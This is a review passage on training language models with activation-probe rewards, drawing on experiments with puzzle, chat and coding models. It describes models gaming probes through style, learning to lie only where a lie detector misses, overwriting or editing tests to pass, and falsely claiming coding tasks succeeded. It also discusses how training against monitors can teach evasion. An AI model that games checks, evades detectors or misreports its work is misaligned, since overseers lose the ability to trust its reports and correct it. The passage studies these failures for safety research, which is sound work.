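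An invented example shows why training can lead a model to raise its score through style. Suppose a wrong answer in a plain style gets a total of −2 from the probe before conversion to a probability, and a right equation and a methodical style each add 3. A right answer in a plain style then has a total of 1 and scores 0.73, and so does a wrong answer in a methodical style. This does limited harm when the probe only selects among answers, because a methodical style is some evidence that an answer is right. During training, however, the model can adopt that style on every puzzle, including those where it can't find the right equation.

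The marker count covers only run B and compares it with the model trained on the exact rule, not with run B's starting point. Some of the difference may therefore have existed before training with the probe reward. In run A, the model learned a different exploit, writing many answers in each attempt, whereas in run B it settled on one. A fix for one particular style would probably not have been enough.

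Yeung and Ramaswamy also repeated the steering test after run A. This time the probe's direction gave 8.3 points more accuracy than a random vector at one strength, and they conclude that training had made the direction partly causal. The evidence is weak because each condition had only about 100 attempts, so a gap of that size could be chance. Accuracy with the probe's direction was 25.3%, barely above the 23.7% without steering, and most of the gap came from the random vector lowering accuracy. A second direction that also predicted correctness, but which the model had not trained on, had no effect.

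### Why did one probe reward work and the other fail?

The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| Task | Correct or retract a doubtful claim | Find an equation |
| What the probe reads | A fixed copy of the original model | A copy reloaded from recent checkpoints |
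| Other parts of the reward | Checks on readability, action and detail; a limit on retractions | None |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Training steps | 360 | 100 |

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Goodfire emphasizes that its probe read a fixed copy of the model, and argues that this leaves the model being trained to change its words rather than its activations. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also read a copy that was fixed within each round, but they reloaded the copy from the latest checkpoint at the start of the next round. Changes in the model's activations could therefore affect the reward in the next round.

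Scoring with a fixed copy of the model would have blocked that way of raising the score, but probably not the main one. The style that raised the score was in the text, so a fixed model might well have given the same text a high score too. Scoring the final solutions with the original model would be a simple way to check this.

The extra reward terms are a more likely explanation. Gemma drifted towards easy retractions within 60 steps, then moved back after the penalty on them had built up. The puzzle model's reward had no term to counter its drift. Gemma's probes were also trained on far more data, including about 374,000 corrections that had missed the error. Most of those were presumably fluent, so fluency would have been a poor predictor of success.

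The task may matter most. Gemma could nearly always earn its reward honestly by retracting a claim, which requires doubt about the claim but no knowledge of the truth. The puzzle model could earn its reward honestly only by solving more puzzles, and imitating the right style was easier. Writing code is closer to solving puzzles in this respect, unless the designers also reward the model for reporting that it has no working program.

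A probe reward could work better or worse on a larger model, which has more ability for the reward to draw out but may also be better at finding flaws in the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward experiment on their larger model.

### Keeping the verifier in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three arrangements that use the probe without making it the goal. The first multiplies the two scores:

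$$\text{reward} = \text{verifier} \times \text{probe}$$

The exact rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer with a perfect probe score therefore earns 0.1, less than the 0.5 earned by a right answer with a probe score of 0.5. There was no collapse after 100 steps. The model's first answer was right 61.1% of the time, against 58.3% after training with the verifier alone, but the difference was not significant in an analysis of one attempt per puzzle. For code, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends basing the reward on execution and making secondary rewards conditional on it where possible.

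With real test suites, the product would be only as safe as the tests. If a wrong program passes a lenient suite, it gets the full verifier score, and the probe's score decides its reward. Among such programs, training would favour the ones the probe scores as correct.

In the second arrangement, the probe only selects which attempts to train on, and the verifier supplies the rewards. The model makes eight attempts at each puzzle, and training uses the four with the highest probe scores. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. But the average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91, so even selection changed the model's behavior. An average below one also means that some attempts contained no complete answer.

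The third arrangement uses the probe as a baseline, to make training less noisy. Their training method compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same puzzle. The proposal is to compare it with the others' average probe score instead:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the verifier's reward for attempt $i$, $v_j$ is the probe's score for attempt $j$, and $G$ is the number of attempts. As in GRPO, a positive $A_i$ makes the attempt more likely in future. If the other attempts have probe scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the baseline is 0.4, so $A_i$ is 0.6 for an attempt with a reward of 1 and −0.4 for an attempt with a reward of 0. The attempt's own probe score isn't used to calculate $A_i$, so the model gains nothing by raising it, and on average the update points in the same direction as before.

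Yeung and Ramaswamy argued for this design and wrote the code, but did not run the comparison. Even if the design works as intended, it would make learning steadier without producing a better model, and the ordinary baseline already provides some of that steadiness.

They conclude that a probe is safer the less the policy's training signal depends on it. The key factor seems to be whether a wrong answer can earn more reward by scoring well on the probe. It can earn almost the full reward this way when the probe is the whole reward, at most 0.1 with the product design, and nothing with the baseline design. All three designs need a verifier for every attempt, so none helps where trustworthy tests are missing.

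### Subtracting a probe's score

A probe can also be used to remove something from a reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another study from Goodfire, did this in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. If the better answers happen to contain more bold text, the model learns to use bold text. To prevent this, they subtract a score for the unwanted trait:

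$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Suppose a heavily formatted answer has a reward of 2.0 and a plain one has 1.5, and their scores for bold text are 1.0 and 0.2. If we subtract λ times each score from the reward, with λ = 1, the rewards become 1.0 and 1.3, so the plain answer now has the higher reward.

None of the experiments involved code correctness. For Llama 3.1 8B, subtraction was among the best methods for returning the use of bold text, emoji, tables and similar formatting towards its level before preference training, usually with little loss on general benchmarks. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was also the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

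The side effects matter for any correctness probe. A linear probe for one kind of formatting tended to detect style in general, so reducing bold text also reduced emoji and tables. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less. Bhalla and colleagues then tried to suppress four narrower behaviours, such as flattering users who asked about physics. Even with the best method for each, only one fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute this to overlap between such behaviours and others that the model learns from the same data.

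One possible repair for the puzzle reward is to subtract a score for methodical style. But where style and correctness are correlated, this would probably remove part of the correctness signal too. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training the probe on right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, but they have not tested this.

### The nearest experiments on code

Studies of rewards for code mostly compare signals from outside the model. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), for example, covers rewards based on running the program, static analysis, format, similarity and syntax. In that study, a narrow reward for valid syntax lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%.

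Two studies do use activations while training a model to write code, but to detect cheating. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave models access to the function that runs the tests, so that a model could replace the tests with a harmless print statement. They built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with code, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem and fixing it properly. For attempts with an above-average shortcut score, they changed the reward to

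$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - 2\,\sigma(z)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for that problem and $\sigma(z)$ rises from 0.5 at the average towards 1. An attempt one standard deviation above average has its reward of 3.5 turned into −1.6.

| Model | Cheating, no intervention | Cheating, reduced reward | Solved, no intervention | Solved, reduced reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
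| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

The "solved" columns use tests the model could not change. Phi-4-mini recovered most of the 15.2% it reached when trained without access to the tests. Subtracting a penalty worked much less well than multiplying for every model, and left Phi-4-mini cheating 64.8% of the time. Cheating remained common even with multiplying, and Wu and Tang point out that restricting access to the tests would be simpler.

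Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, had less success with a similar loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and subtracted a penalty whenever a probe detected cheating. Most runs still learned to cheat, and the final models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. When they instead dropped the flagged attempts from training, the model no longer learned to shift its activations away from the probe, but it still learned forms of cheating that the probe missed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise found that removing the forbidden attempts did not reliably prevent cheating on a number puzzle with a loophole.

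Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the real probe or better, even where the probe had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to write the kind of program a probe always misses, but it can't learn to exploit random mistakes. A correctness probe for code would have the same problem, and a high AUC on programs written before training would not reveal it.

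## Does training on an internal signal make the model more honest?

Training on an internal signal can make a model more honest, but it can also teach the model to lie when the signal won't detect it. The main experiment used chat rather than code, and its outcome depended largely on how many lies the detector caught. For code, researchers have trained models against signals of cheating, with mixed results. No published study appears to have tested whether training on a correctness probe makes a model's reports about its own code more truthful.

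### What honesty means for a coding model

For a model that writes code, honesty has three parts that researchers can test:

- It does not game the tests, for example by replacing them with ones that always pass.
- It reports truthfully whether its code works and how it checked.
- Its stated confidence matches its success rate, so about 80% of the programs it calls 80% likely to work do work.

A model can act badly on a task and still report honestly what it did. *Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, coding tasks in which one test contradicted the others. In a version that did not forbid editing tests, the model edited the contradictory test in nine of 12 runs and submitted its work as done. Its actions alone look like cheating, but it disclosed the edit in all nine reports.

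A model can also make a false report without lying. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that was repairing a database. It added code to create the missing tables and told the user that they would now exist. The tables were not created, because every command began with a comment and the agent's code discarded any command that started that way. The agent discovered this only after the user complained, so it had probably believed its own report.

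If an agent says its code works when it doesn't, an error signal should be high because the code is wrong. A deception signal, which researchers fit to truthful and deceptive statements, should be low if the agent believed its claim. The reverse can happen when an agent writes a working program but falsely says that it ran the tests. Training on an error signal could therefore improve a model's code without changing its willingness to mislead, and training on a deception signal would not help with mistakes the model does not recognize.

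### A lie detector in the training labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a deception signal on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They built about 65,000 chat examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a company's finance chief asks its app whether anything unusual has happened. The background facts include a fault that caused unsuitable content to be recommended to children. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies any incident.

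The lie detector was a logistic regression probe on the middle layer's hidden state at the last token. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. They simulated a rater who prefers a lie to the truth unless the detector exposes it. A truthful answer had a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the rater prefers the truth is

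$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

By this formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie does so 12% of the time, although Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as about 5%.

They trained models on these labels in two ways. Offline training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the fixed pairs of answers. Online training used GRPO, in which the model writes new answers and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

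| Training | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 95% | 8% |
| Online | 57% | 93% |
| Offline | 82% | 15% |

Online training produced mostly deceptive models, with deception rates above 85%, when the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies. Offline training kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The jump may occur because a model that tries many answers to each question gets direct feedback on which ones score well, so it can learn to tell only the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave explain the gap between the two methods similarly, since offline training has only one fixed pair of answers per question to learn from. The average value of a lie does not explain the jump. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, that average is $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$, which is less than the 1 for telling the truth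 whenever $t$ is above a third. At 70% detection, it is −0.1.

The KL penalty also mattered, though it helps only if the reference model is honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, but deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty's strength made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

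These conditions would be hard to meet with today's signals for code. Miglani and colleagues' best AUC for attempts at the same task was 0.842. If the scores of working and faulty programs follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUC would have to flag about 45% of working programs to catch 90% of faulty ones. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers another test, but not if it lowers the reward. The chat task was also easier in one respect, because the truth was always in the prompt, whereas a model that has written a faulty program may be unable to describe it correctly.

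### Penalizing cheating on tests

Frontier models, like small research models, sometimes game tests. Researchers can measure this with coding problems that no honest solution can pass. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such problems and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. A prompt telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively, but did not eliminate cheating.

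In an earlier round of experiments in December 2025, Wong and colleagues' attempts to train this behaviour out with a probe had looked more promising. Without any intervention, Qwen3-4B ended up cheating 79% of the time by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They compared penalising flagged attempts with screening them out of training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 forum post defending probe rewards, cites their finding that a penalty triggered by a probe stopped the cheating in every run, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time.

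With perfect labels, both methods worked, with cheating staying near zero under the penalty and reaching 0.9% under screening. With imperfect labels, the penalty generally prevented more cheating, but screening reduced the model's coding performance by about 2 percentage points less at the same label accuracy. The penalty lowers the reward for a wrongly flagged program, which teaches the model to avoid something harmless, whereas screening only wastes the attempt.

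Each setting had only three runs, so the probe's early success may have been luck, and it did not hold up in the later experiments.

The size of the penalty is part of the problem. In the early experiment, a correct program earned 3 points plus 0.5 for proper formatting, and a detected cheat lost 3. If the detector catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest failure earns 0.5, so on problems that the model can't solve, cheating still pays. In general, if the detector catches a share $t$ of cheats, the penalty must satisfy

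$$\text{penalty} > \frac{3}{t}$$

That is 3.3 points at 90% detection and 4.3 at 70%. A larger penalty also costs honest programs more whenever the detector is wrong.

A probe may be unnecessary for detecting cheating that is visible in the output. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems, not code, using a checker designed to accept one particular wrong answer, which the prompt displayed. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the displayed number every time. A probe on its activations identified the copied answers with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing each answer with the number in the prompt identified all of them. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

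A follow-up experiment was meant to produce subtler cheating by accepting only answers that showed their working. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic properly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. A probe would be more valuable for detecting cheating that no simple check can find, but this experiment produced no such cheating. It also used a single small model on a toy task, and real projects offer more ways to cheat.

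### How often do agents falsely claim success?

Published rates of false success claims range from under 2% to about 80%, largely because researchers count different things. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers the same collection but counts only severe cases of overselling.

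Other researchers set the tasks themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) had agents build on their own code over a series of steps. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, then checked records of the agents' actions to see whether they had opened each file. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes agents that write code to operate simulated personal apps.

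| Source | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions with severe overselling of success | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37% |
| *Multi-step SWE* | Failed steps that the agent called complete, naming no shortcoming | 52% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Failures that the agent presented as successes | 76% |
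| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews that hid the gap or claimed to be complete | 80% |

The last three rates are shares of failed or incomplete work, so they are higher than rates across all sessions. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, for example, 55% of all runs were misleading, a lower share than among incomplete reviews alone, because about a third of the reviews covered every file. Their standard was lenient, since even one line from a file counted as covering it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

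A claim of completion is only weak evidence that the code works. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents reported completion without qualification in 73% of successful steps and 52% of failed ones. If half of all steps succeed, a step with such a report has a 58% chance of having succeeded. Many of the false reports probably reflect weak checks rather than lies, as agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests for a web-page layout program, but only two of them were of the kind it was getting wrong, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

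Honesty also varies between models and tests. The two Claude models in *Multi-step SWE* reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for the others. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's system card, puts the rate of dishonest coding summaries at 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. But in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 runs. Newer models can be less honest than earlier ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models.

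Some training may encourage false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges infer success from the same confident closing language that appears in false reports. If such a judge supplies the reward, the model can get a higher score by sounding as if it has finished the task.

### Do activations contradict the claim?

A probe could help if the model's activations showed that a task had failed when the model reported success. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested a version of this on phone, shopping and household tasks, but not on coding. The models judged whether an agent had succeeded, and in the hardest cases the record contained a claim of success either way. On the shopping tasks, the models' own scores separated real from false successes with an AUC of only 0.53–0.65, while probes on their hidden states reached 1.00.

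Obvious clues in the text may be enough to identify failures on the shopping and household tasks, so the perfect score is limited evidence. The phone tasks are a better test because failure is only implicit in long descriptions of the screen. Across all the phone cases, with and without a success claim, the probes reached 0.77–0.80 and a text-only classifier reached 0.59. Evidence of failure was therefore easier to read from the hidden states than from the text. This does not show that a model knows its own claim is false, because these models were judging a record rather than making the claim.

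The equivalent test for code needs examples of agents making false claims, which can be hard to produce on purpose. In *Truthgate*, Qwen3.5-4B did not hide any failures in 36 runs on impossible tasks, so there were no lies to train a probe on. The reports that Yang and colleagues collected could supply real examples, but many may be honest mistakes, and a probe trained on them might detect errors rather than lies.

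A probe would also have to compete with checking the agent's report against a record of its actions. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with that record. On 419 reports, its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 0.93. The same model scored about 0.80 when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. This method works with closed models and identifies which claim is false, but it can only check what the record contains.

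If a detector of either kind supplied a training reward, developers would also have to make admitting failure worthwhile. Suppose a false claim of success earns 1 if the detector misses it and 0 if the detector catches it, while an honest admission of failure earns 0.2. A model that knows its code has failed then earns more on average by admitting it only if the detector catches more than 80% of false claims. Raising the reward for admissions to 0.5 lowers that threshold to 50%, but it also makes the model more likely to give up on a program that might work.

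### Stated confidence

Training on internal signals could also affect how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. Rewarding certainty is unlikely to make stated confidence accurate, since Jin and colleagues' self-certainty reward raised the model's token-level confidence in both correct and incorrect programs.

A reward can instead pay for accuracy. Let $c$ be the model's stated chance that its program works and $y$ the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A standard choice is

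$$\text{reward} = 1 - (c - y)^2$$

If a kind of program passes 40% of the time, the model gets the highest average reward by stating 40%. A correctness probe's score could replace $y$ where there are no tests, but then the best value of $c$ is the probe's average score. If the probe gives those programs an average of 0.7, the model will learn to state 70% instead of 40%, reproducing the probe's error.

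### Should developers train on probes at all?

Some AI safety researchers call it "the most forbidden technique" to train a model on the tools used to inspect it, because those tools may stop working as the model adapts. Goodfire's use of probe rewards revived the dispute in 2026. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* defends such rewards partly on the basis of how reinforcement learning updates a model. In its simplest form, the update is

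$$\text{change in parameters} \propto r \times \nabla \log \pi(\text{answer})$$

Here $\pi(\text{answer})$ is the probability the model gives its answer, $\nabla$ gives the change in parameters that would raise that probability fastest, and $r$ is the reward. The probe affects only $r$, so it makes some answers more likely and others less, but it does not directly push the model to write the same answer with different activations.

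Critics reply that this is not very reassuring, because the model's activations produce its answers and training will still reinforce any lie that the probe misses. If one attempt in 10,000 is such a lie, a run of 200 steps with 256 attempts per step, the size of Wong and colleagues' early runs, would include about five. Commercial training runs are far longer. Both sides accept that a model can learn to write text that a probe misjudges, but they disagree about how often this will happen in practice and whether honest answers will be easier to find through training.

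The evidence on code is mixed. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of models that could pass by hard-coding test cases, found that training against a detector can teach models concealment instead of honesty. But as the forum post points out, stronger KL and detection penalties made training in that study much more likely to produce honest models. With high enough penalties, the honest models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat, for all four models studied. Cundy and Gleave's results on chat also support using accurate detectors and strong KL penalties.

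The post's main condition is that developers keep some measure of honesty out of training, and that this measure should not miss the same errors as the probe. A second probe trained on the same examples may not qualify, because it could make the same mistakes. For code, better options include hidden tests and a record of the commands the agent ran, provided developers keep those out of the reward too.
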